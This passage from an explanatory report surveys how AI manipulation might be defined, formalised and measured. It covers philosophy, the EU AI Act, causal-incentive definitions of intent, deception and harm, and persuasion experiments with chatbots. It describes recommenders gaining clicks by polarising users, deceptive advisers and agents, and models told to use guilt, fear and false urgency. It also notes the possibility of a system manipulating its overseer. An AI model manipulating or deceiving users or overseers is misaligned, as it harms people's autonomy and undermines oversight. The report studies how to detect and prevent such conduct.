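| Moving story | Yes | Only if the reader misses its purpose | No, if the feeling fits the facts | No |
| One-sided political briefing | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The doctor's word is the only case that gets the same verdict in every column, and the verdicts would differ there too if the patient agreed because a refusal would annoy her doctor, since she would then be under pressure. The briefing is the case that matters most for elections, and it passes the loose test of reason because it contains only reasons.

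Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that an influence can be more or less like the clearest examples, and no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. A specification could score messages for secrecy, exploited weaknesses and unwanted effects, then forbid any message above a certain score, but on Cohen's view no cut-off would be the correct one. Cass Sunstein also doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation.

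### Four components for AI systems

Philosophers mostly defined manipulation with human manipulators in mind. Carroll and colleagues sort definitions that might apply to AI systems by four components: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward, or reduces its loss, during training. For instance, a recommender trained to keep people watching may do better if it makes their tastes more predictable. Some definitions of manipulation require such an incentive, because human manipulators usually gain something. But a language model can learn guilt trips without this incentive, by learning to predict the novels in its training data. Its loss depends on how well it predicts the text, not on how a user later responds. A user who gives in to a guilt trip has as much reason to complain as if the system had an incentive.

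Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. If manipulation did not require intent, a system that tries actions at random and once hits on a harmful trick would count as a manipulator. But the requirement may be too strict even for people. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and some recklessness about how to reach it. A man who sulks until his partner gives way, for example, may never have thought of it as manipulation. Researchers have proposed causal definitions of intent, but there is no agreed way to measure it in an AI system.

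Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. People who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The charity's donor fits neither description. She sees how the letter is meant to influence her and resents it, but she could throw it away, so she has more than one acceptable option. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of. If not knowing how the system chose its words is enough, nearly everything a chatbot writes is covert.

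Most people want to prevent harm, and a definition of manipulation that leaves it out can cover too much. It could include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn, because the program is designed to change their minds. However, people can also manipulate someone for her own good. In one of Noggle's examples, a friend manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. He may have been right to do it, but another way would have been better, and a definition that requires harm can't explain why. Requiring harm also raises a political question, because someone has to decide which changes in a voter's opinions are bad for him.

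### The legal definition

Legislators had to settle on some wording anyway. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

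1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

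There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend this. The guidelines note, citing Carroll and colleagues, that a system may learn manipulation from its training data. However, the ban doesn't apply if the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken proper precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

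The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists physical, psychological and financial harm as the kinds that count. Whether harm is significant depends on factors including its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Lawful persuasion is exempt. According to DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines describe it as appealing to reason and emotion while explaining the AI system's objectives and functioning.

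Probably none of the six cases above would break this law if an AI system produced them. Neither the small donation to charity nor the coat is a significant harm. The one-sided briefing comes closest, because the guidelines recognise that even accurate information can mislead, but a regulator would have to show that it caused significant harm or was likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum says that automated profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them.

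The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether to change the list of bans in Article 5. Most of the member states present at its consultation saw no need, partly because nobody had experience of enforcement, which was not due to begin until August 2026. The proposals that the Commission judged to fall short of the threshold for a ban included one against AI-generated personas in political messaging. Legislators did add two bans to Article 5 that year, but neither changes the test for manipulation. The additions prohibit AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate content made without consent, and have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

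### Standards and rules

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule that a camera can apply, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard that a judge applies after hearing what happened. Article 5 mostly consists of standards. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that applying the article requires a case-by-case assessment.

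A specification writer could turn some of it into conditions a machine can check. A program can search a video for images shown for less than a set number of milliseconds. "Reasonably likely" could become a probability, and financial harm could become a sum of money. Checking whether people made a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" requires a do-nothing comparison like ARIA's, applied to people's decisions.

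"Appreciably impairing" someone's ability to decide and the significance of psychological harm are much harder to formalize. A modeller can always choose a number for each, but a verifier will keep applying that number even in cases the lawmakers never imagined, where a judge could consider the purpose of the standard.

### Process, intention or result

Anyone formally defining Manipulated must first decide what it is a property of. For example, an AI assistant might tell the earlier crash stories to a nervous traveller, who then stays at home.

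If manipulation is a property of the process, it depends on whether the stories informed the traveller's judgement of the risk or set off a fear that overrode it. The messages are identical in both cases, so the world model has to represent how he reasons. If manipulation is a property of the intention, it depends on why the assistant picked those stories. The modeller then needs less detail about the traveller but has to find out what the assistant was aiming at, and the definition misses a system that frightens people without planning to. If manipulation is a property of the result, it depends on whether he stayed at home when he would otherwise have flown. This definition is the easiest of the three to state, but it would also count a sound warning about a storm that kept him at home, and it would not count a failed attempt at manipulation.

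A definition can combine these properties, and how much it covers depends on whether it joins them with "and" or "or". Article 5 joins a technique, a distortion and a harm with "and", so a system escapes the ban if any one of them is missing. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Wrongly blocking a message does far less damage than wrongly imposing a fine of that size, so a specification for a gatekeeper could use "or" instead. The gatekeeper would then also block some charity appeals and perhaps some novels.

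## Formal definitions of non-manipulation

Computer scientists have written separate, exact definitions of intention, deception, harm, incentives to change someone's opinions, and unwanted shifts in taste, but none of these captures manipulation as a whole. Nearly all of them use causal models, which record what depends on what, so that a modeller can work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists honesty, deception and manipulation among the concepts that researchers have defined precisely with such models.

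### Incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, consider a recommender that shows a user either political or apolitical posts and earns a reward for clicks. They draw this as a causal influence diagram, a graph with a node for each quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects another. The choice of post is a decision node, because the system sets it. Clicks are a utility node, because they are what the system earns its reward for. The user's opinion is an ordinary node, which the system neither sets directly nor earns anything for directly. Two routes lead from the decision to the reward:

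post → clicks

post → opinion → clicks

The first route exists because some posts attract more clicks than others. The second exists because posts change people's opinions, which affect what they click on. To calculate with the diagram, a modeller adds a rule for each node that computes its value from the values of the nodes pointing to it and some random noise.

Let U be the number of clicks. Suppose the system shows its best post, but the user's opinion develops as it would have after some other post d. Call the resulting number of clicks U(O_d). The system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion if, for every optimal policy, there is a post d for which

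E[U(O_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E is the expected value, given what the system knows when it chooses. In other words, changing the opinion and nothing else would change the expected reward, so part of what the system gains or loses by its choice comes through the user's opinion.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. If there is no path, either the post can't affect the opinion or the opinion can't affect the clicks, so changing the opinion in the formula makes no difference. If there is a path, some set of numbers for the diagram produces an incentive, although the real numbers might not. Checking for a path therefore never misses an incentive in a correctly drawn diagram, but it can flag one that doesn't exist.

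The test also suggests a repair. Designers could reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that changing the user's opinion no longer affects the reward. But the model has to predict what the user would click with their original opinion. If engineers train it on people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, the reward can again depend on changed opinions, even if the diagram doesn't show it. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and that drawing it requires knowing the causal structure.

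### Opinions as a delicate state

Another repair would be to reward the recommender for giving people good opinions, but someone would then have to specify which opinions are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to deliberately influence in harmful ways. Political beliefs are their example. There may be no defensible ranking of such beliefs, and it might be unethical to build one into a machine.

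They propose a path-specific objective, which leaves the effect on opinion out of the score. The designer picks a default action ā, such as showing a neutral post. An action a then gets the score

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z is the delicate state and Z_ā is the value it would have had after the default action. The score is the reward that a would earn if opinions had developed as they would have under ā. Since the action can't change Z_ā, there is no path through opinion in the scored model, and the control incentive disappears.

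Suppose a recommender must choose between a neutral post and a partisan one. The neutral post earns 5 clicks today and leaves a 0.2 chance that the user becomes polarised. The partisan post earns 4 clicks and raises that chance to 0.6. Tomorrow a polarised user will click 10 times and any other user 4 times. The neutral post therefore leads to an expected 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 clicks tomorrow, and the partisan post to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. In the last column below, the only change is that the partisan post earns 6 clicks today.

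| | Neutral post | Partisan post (4 today) | Partisan post (6 today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks today | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Clicks tomorrow | 5.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| **Total clicks** | 10.2 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Clicks tomorrow, with opinions as after the neutral post | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| **Path-specific score** | 10.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 |

With the original numbers, a recommender that maximises clicks picks the partisan post, by 11.6 to 10.2. That post gets one fewer click today but 2.4 more tomorrow, and the later gain occurs only because some users become polarised. A recommender with the path-specific objective picks the neutral post, by 10.2 to 9.2.

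If the partisan post gets 6 clicks today, the system also chooses it under the path-specific objective, by 11.2 to 10.2. The user's chance of becoming polarised still rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but this is a side effect of showing the more popular post, because the system no longer has any incentive to change opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it.

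Their own simulation was not stable. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. With path-specific objectives, users' tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and did so somewhat even when articles were chosen at random.

The method can also remove influence that people want. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests it in a game where an adviser knows a number and another player bets on it. The adviser usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Cutting the path from the advice to the bet removed the adviser's reason to help as well as its reason to mislead, so it learned nothing. A tutoring system would have the same problem, because its purpose is to change what pupils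 believe.

A designer could exclude a narrower path from the objective. If the causal diagram had one node for what a message teaches a voter and another for how much it frightens him, the objective could count only the effects that pass through the first. This would come close to treating manipulation as a property of the process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates someone's capacity to reason, but in words rather than in a causal model. Putting that definition in a diagram would require separating information from fear in a real mind. Carroll and colleagues warn in their survey that it is often unclear where a person's preferences end and their beliefs begin, or even where the person ends and the AI system begins.

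*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to systems that act over many steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent receives only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval for each action, so by the path test it has no control incentive over later states. A MONA recommender would have no incentive to polarise users today to get more clicks tomorrow, unless the overseer approved of the plan. It would still have a control incentive over the present state and the approval itself, so the theorem doesn't rule out manipulating a user within a single step or manipulating the overseer.

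### Intention and deception

When the partisan post earns 6 clicks, the click-maximising recommender and the path-specific one show the same post, and the user is equally likely to become polarised. The recommenders differ only in why they chose it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can distinguish the two. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

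In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob wouldn't light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it. Lawyers also use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects.

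In simplified form, suppose an agent follows policy π when it could have followed π′. It intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed at the values it takes under π]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

With the original numbers, the click-maximiser expects 11.6 clicks from the partisan post. If opinions were guaranteed to develop as they do after that post, the neutral post would bring 5 + 7.6 = 12.6 clicks, so the click-maximiser intends the polarisation. If the partisan post earns 6 clicks today, its total rises to 13.6, and fixing opinions is no longer enough to make the neutral post as good. The neutral post matches that total only if today's clicks are also fixed at 6, so the recommender intends both today's clicks and the polarisation.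 For the path-specific recommender, fixing today's clicks is enough by itself, so it doesn't intend the polarisation.

An auditor usually can't see an AI system's goals, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome and check whether the system's behaviour changes. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It didn't hint when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but it did when the user mentioned an apple. The test agrees with the definition for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment, which real systems only approximate.

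Applied naively, the test can find an intention where there is none. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Under the test, this change in behaviour would imply that GPT-4 had intended him to learn. The test can also miss an intention. In the 6-click case, if an auditor fixes only the user's opinion, the click-maximiser still chooses the partisan post, so the auditor may wrongly conclude that it did not intend to change that opinion. To detect the intention, the auditor has to fix opinions and today's clicks together, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every such combination is infeasible in practice.

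Deception adds beliefs to intention. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others, under which an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ (phi) if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Under this definition, T believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

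Their example is a war game in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender holds its position or retreats. A weak defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for retreating. It holds its position because the attacker then stays away and it gets 2 points, whereas retreating would bring an attack and leave it with 1. By holding its position, it deceives the attacker about its strength.

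This definition works well for a chatbot that knowingly gives voters a false polling date. A one-sided briefing made of true statements counts as deception only if the modeller includes a further statement, such as "this briefing leaves out nothing important". Nagging never counts. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) defines deception more narrowly, requiring that the deceiver expect to benefit and that the victim act against its own interest.

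Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition as a check during training. Their program tested each new policy in every possible situation and, if it was deceptive, kept the previous honest policy. In both of their games the agent learned the best honest policy, including the game where the path-specific adviser learned nothing. This method resembles a guaranteed safe AI verifier with a backup controller. It depended on having games small enough to check exhaustively and an honest policy to start from.

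### A price on changed tastes

Designers can also leave the incentive in place and charge the system for the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers u_t, and the item she picks as another list x_t. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives her engagement, written x_t·u_t. The distance between her actual tastes and a "safe" course of development is

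D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t(safe)]

summed over time. It measures how much more she engages with what she picked than she would have if her tastes had developed safely. As safe courses, they try her initial tastes and the tastes she would develop under a recommender that chose at random, which they call natural preference shifts. The recommender then maximises a weighted sum of her actual engagement and her engagement as judged by each of the safe courses.

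In their simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored 7.49 for engagement but −1.09 when judged by users' natural tastes. Adding the penalty lowered engagement by about 30 percent, to 5.28, but raised the second score to 4.57 and kept users' tastes closer to the safe courses. Some improvement in the second score was to be expected, because the training optimised for it directly. The users were also simulated, in a setting designed to reward manipulating them.

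In the two-post example, if all three terms have equal weight, this penalty cuts the incentive to polarise the user to a third but does not remove it. Suppose both safe courses are the opinions that follow the neutral post. The neutral post then scores 3 × 10.2 = 30.6 and the original partisan post 11.6 + 9.2 + 9.2 = 30.0, so the penalised recommender shows the neutral post. But if the partisan post earned 4.5 clicks today, it would score 31.5 and be shown instead, although it would still earn fewer clicks today than the neutral one. The click-maximiser will give up as many as 2.4 clicks today to polarise the user, the penalised recommender as many as 0.8, and the path-specific one none.

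It also does not prevent the side effect, since a partisan post that earns 6 clicks today wins easily, with 36.0. A designer could penalise the polarisation itself, for example by subtracting 1 click for every 10 percentage points of added risk. The partisan post would then lose 4 of its 13.6 clicks and fall below the neutral post. But if the designer measures the change from users' initial opinions, the system gains by keeping those opinions fixed, even when a voter would have changed his mind after talking to a neighbour. Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender that only minimised the distance from initial tastes would try to keep its users from changing.

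### Harm compared with a default

None of these definitions, apart from the narrower one of deception, requires that the person ends up worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā. If action a led to outcome y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* under ā, given a and y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

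where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced, and U is the person's own utility. Outcomes that would have been worse under the default count as zero, so benefits to one person can't cancel harm to another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 of 100 patients survive. The 20 who die under the first treatment would have died anyway. If the second kills patients whether or not they would have survived the disease, about 10 of the 20 it kills would have lived without it. The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. ARIA's one-line specification also compares an action with doing nothing.

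Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment. Retraining the system in the new environment does not prevent this.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened if a system had done nothing can excuse systems that together cause harm. Suppose two companies' assistants give a voter the same wrong polling date, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and he misses the election as a result. Each assistant passes the test because the other's message alone would have misled him.

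Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, handle such cases with a more careful definition of causation. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
2. The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

To test for causation, the modeller may hold some facts fixed as they really were. The afternoon message did not mislead the voter, because he already had the wrong date. If the modeller holds fixed that the afternoon message did not mislead him, he would have voted without the morning message, so the morning assistant harmed him.

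One version of Richens and colleagues' definition follows particular causal paths and can deal with cases like this one, but Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller could choose the paths to get the desired result. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable except in simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm will usually be small enough to check every possibility. That seems reasonable for one voter and a polling date, but much less so for an electorate.

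Both definitions also need a utility that ranks outcomes. Missing an election by mistake is plainly worse than voting in it, but it is hard to say whether a voter is worse off for having moved to the left or the right, and that difficulty is what made opinions delicate.

### The choice of baseline

Every definition that compares what happened with something else needs a baseline, and the designer usually picks it. In the two-post example the choice doesn't matter, because any default adds the same number of clicks for tomorrow to both scores. It does matter if the recommender must also schedule tomorrow's post today. A partisan follow-up would get 10 clicks from a polarised user and 2 from anyone else, and a neutral follow-up would get 4 from everybody. If today's default is the neutral post, the partisan follow-up scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 clicks, so the system schedules the neutral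 one, which scores 4. If the default is the partisan post, the partisan follow-up scores 6.8, so the system schedules it instead. A platform that already shows mostly partisan posts could therefore call them the default and be certified as non-manipulative while continuing to show them.

No baseline is obviously the natural one. Using a person's initial state makes any change suspect, but people change without being manipulated, and a news service is supposed to change what its readers know. The idea behind natural preference shifts was a user who could see all available content and choose freely from it. A random feed is a practical substitute, but hardly anyone would choose one. The definition of intention also depends on a baseline, because it compares the agent's policy with alternatives from a reference set that the modeller supplies.

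Definitions of harm have the same difficulty. Beckers and colleagues note that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. They consider this flexibility a strength because people who disagree about harm can see that they disagree about the default. They also explain why the default shouldn't simply be standard practice. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient. But if following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action doesn't differ from the default and so doesn't count as harm. By the same reasoning, if an assistant's default were its developer's policy, following that policy could never count as harming anyone.

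*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead bases its objective on how well people can reach a wide range of possible goals, so nobody has to decide which opinions they should hold. Somebody must still list the possible goals, and the paper warns that the list can distort the result, for instance if some goals appear in many more variations than others. It considers solving this by treating every state in the world model as a possible goal, but the weight given to each part of life would then depend on how finely the modeller had divided it into states.

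### What no experiment can measure

Even with an agreed baseline, it may be impossible to make the comparison by experiment. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects that extend beyond a single time step. Suppose today's post affects how long a user stays on the platform, and that time affects both her later clicks and her later opinions. The path-specific score depends on her clicks after she has stayed as long as the partisan post would keep her, and on her opinions after she has stayed as long as the neutral post would keep her. No real user can stay for both lengths of time. Designers can calculate the score in a simulation or by making further assumptions, but either way the result comes from a model rather than a measurement.

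Counterfactual harm has this problem even in a single step. Suppose an experiment shows that 20 percent of users become polarised after the neutral post and 60 percent after the partisan one. The harm depends on the share of users whom the partisan post would polarise but the neutral post would not. That share is 40 percent if the partisan post would also polarise everyone whom the neutral post polarises, and 60 percent if the two groups don't overlap at all. The experiment can't determine the share because each user sees only one of the posts.

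A trial that finds no difference between two posts can't rule out harm either. If both posts polarised 20 percent of users, the share of people harmed could be anything from 0 to 20 percent, because the posts might polarise the same people or different ones. A cautious verifier would have to use the upper limit, as it must with any nondeterministic model. That limit is a 0.2 probability of harm for one user, while ARIA's example allows a risk of one in ten thousand for everybody together.

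Removing a control incentive requires much less knowledge. The designer has to include an estimate of Z_ā in the score. As long as that estimate doesn't depend on the system's action, the incentive disappears even if the estimate is wrong. The proof still requires a correct diagram, but not accurate figures for how posts change opinions.

### What a proof would establish

Because the definitions cover different things, a system can pass one and still do what another forbids.

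| Property proved | What the proof establishes | A case that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| No control incentive on opinions | The best policies for this objective gain nothing through their effect on opinions | A chatbot that has copied guilt trips from novels |
| No intention to change opinions | The change is not among the agent's reasons for its choice | A popular post that polarises people as a side effect |
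| No deception | The agent never intentionally causes a decision by someone who holds a false belief that the agent does not share | Nagging, or emotional blackmail with true statements |
| Preference shift within a bound | Tastes stay close to a chosen course, by a chosen measure | A feed that polarises people as fast as the baseline would |
| Counterfactual harm within a bound | People rarely end up worse off than under the default | A lie that another system would have told anyway |

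The first of these is the easiest to prove, but it is a property of the objective, and a trained system may not do what its objective rewards. Carroll and colleagues note that too little data or training may keep a system from acting on an incentive.

A gatekeeper could require several of these properties at once. The partisan post that earns 6 clicks passes the first two tests when the path-specific recommender chooses it. If becoming polarised counts as a harm, the post fails a strict limit on counterfactual harm, because at least 40 percent of users would be harmed who otherwise would not have been. But to apply that limit, someone has to decide that a polarised voter is worse off, which is the kind of judgement path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

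## Whether manipulation can be measured well enough to check a specification

Checking a specification that contains Manipulated(v) requires an observation that settles whether a particular person was manipulated, as a medical record often does for Injured. Depending on the definition, the observation would have to show the system's incentive or intent, whether its influence was covert, or whether the person was harmed.

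### What an auditor would have to observe

Carroll and colleagues point out that an auditor looking for an incentive to manipulate needs to see the whole training setup, including the data, and not only the objective. How far ahead the system plans also matters. One video can't get someone addicted, but a long series might, so a test of single recommendations could miss the incentive. Outsiders seldom get the access they need because companies rarely permit research on their recommenders that could embarrass them.

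Several causal definitions of intent refer to a system's goals and its representation of the world, but a language model contains no explicit record of either. Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, may eventually recover some of this information. In agents trained to play capture-the-flag, for example, researchers found activity that tracks the status of the flag. For now, an auditor mostly has to infer intent from behaviour, as Ward and colleagues did with GPT-4. Carroll and colleagues suggest also checking whether a system adapts to keep its influence over a person. For example, if a chatbot switches to guilt whenever flattery stops working on a simulated user, its influence looks planned.

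The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they noticed the influence. But they may be wrong about what the system did, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. In one experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a model followed instructions to argue for one side of a policy question. When asked whether it had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", the people who talked to it gave an average rating of 3.70 out of 5.

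Experimenters can rely less on self-reports by revealing the influence to participants and measuring how much of it disappears. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the objective than those of people without the interface. But a warning can also make people distrust sound advice, so this result doesn't prove that 78 percent of the influence depended on secrecy. Researchers could separate the two effects by attaching the same warnings to an honest adviser and measuring how much influence it loses.

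Measuring harm requires a baseline, and researchers can't ethically expose people to serious harm to test whether a chatbot would cause it. They use small stakes instead, such as a few pounds of a participant's bonus, so no experiment can directly measure the "significant harm" on which the EU's ban depends.

### The harmful manipulation study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). They define manipulation by whether an influence circumvents a person's reasoning, but they measured two proxies, propensity (how often the model uses manipulative techniques) and efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour).

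Each participant considered a question in public policy, finance or health. The policy questions included whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two invented food supplements. They rated their view or preference on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated it again.

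About a third of the participants learned more by turning over information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

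The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side changed sides.

| | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The study reports these results as odds ratios. On policy, 232 people changed sides with the goal-only model and 276 did not, so the odds were 0.84. With the cards, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, so the odds were 0.46. The odds ratio is therefore 1.83. In health, the difference between the goal-only model and the cards could be due to chance. The health cards were presented as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which made the AI look weaker by comparison.

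Behaviour changed less than belief. About 39 percent of people agreed to sign a petition after talking to the goal-only model, compared with 34 percent after the cards, but donations to a campaign group did not differ significantly. In finance, people who talked to either version of the model were more likely to stake a real bonus on their chosen investment. In health, the model had no significant effect on behaviour. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may not hold in another.

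To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model label every response in the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and turning people against an out-group. It found at least one technique in 30.3 percent of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent from the model given only a goal. Yet the difference in how often the two models changed people's minds on policy, between 49 and 46 percent, was not significant.

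People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt because a user was already resisting. Still, limiting manipulative techniques might not make a system any less effective at changing minds, and a specification that only limits changes of mind could allow many unsuccessful appeals to guilt.

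### How far AI moves political opinions

Other researchers have measured political persuasion by AI on a larger scale, without trying to separate manipulation from honest argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

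The average persuasive setup moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Giving the model personal information about its audience added less than one point. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

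In a study published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. They randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters shifted by up to 10 points (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). About a third of the US effect remained after a month.

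*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with AI therefore has a small lasting effect, but people may have many such conversations.

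The other study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured actions by asking 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. In the second of its two experiments, talking to a persuasive AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An auditor who measured only opinions could therefore miss an assistant that raises turnout among only one candidate's supporters.

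### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the Science study, fact-checking showed that 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

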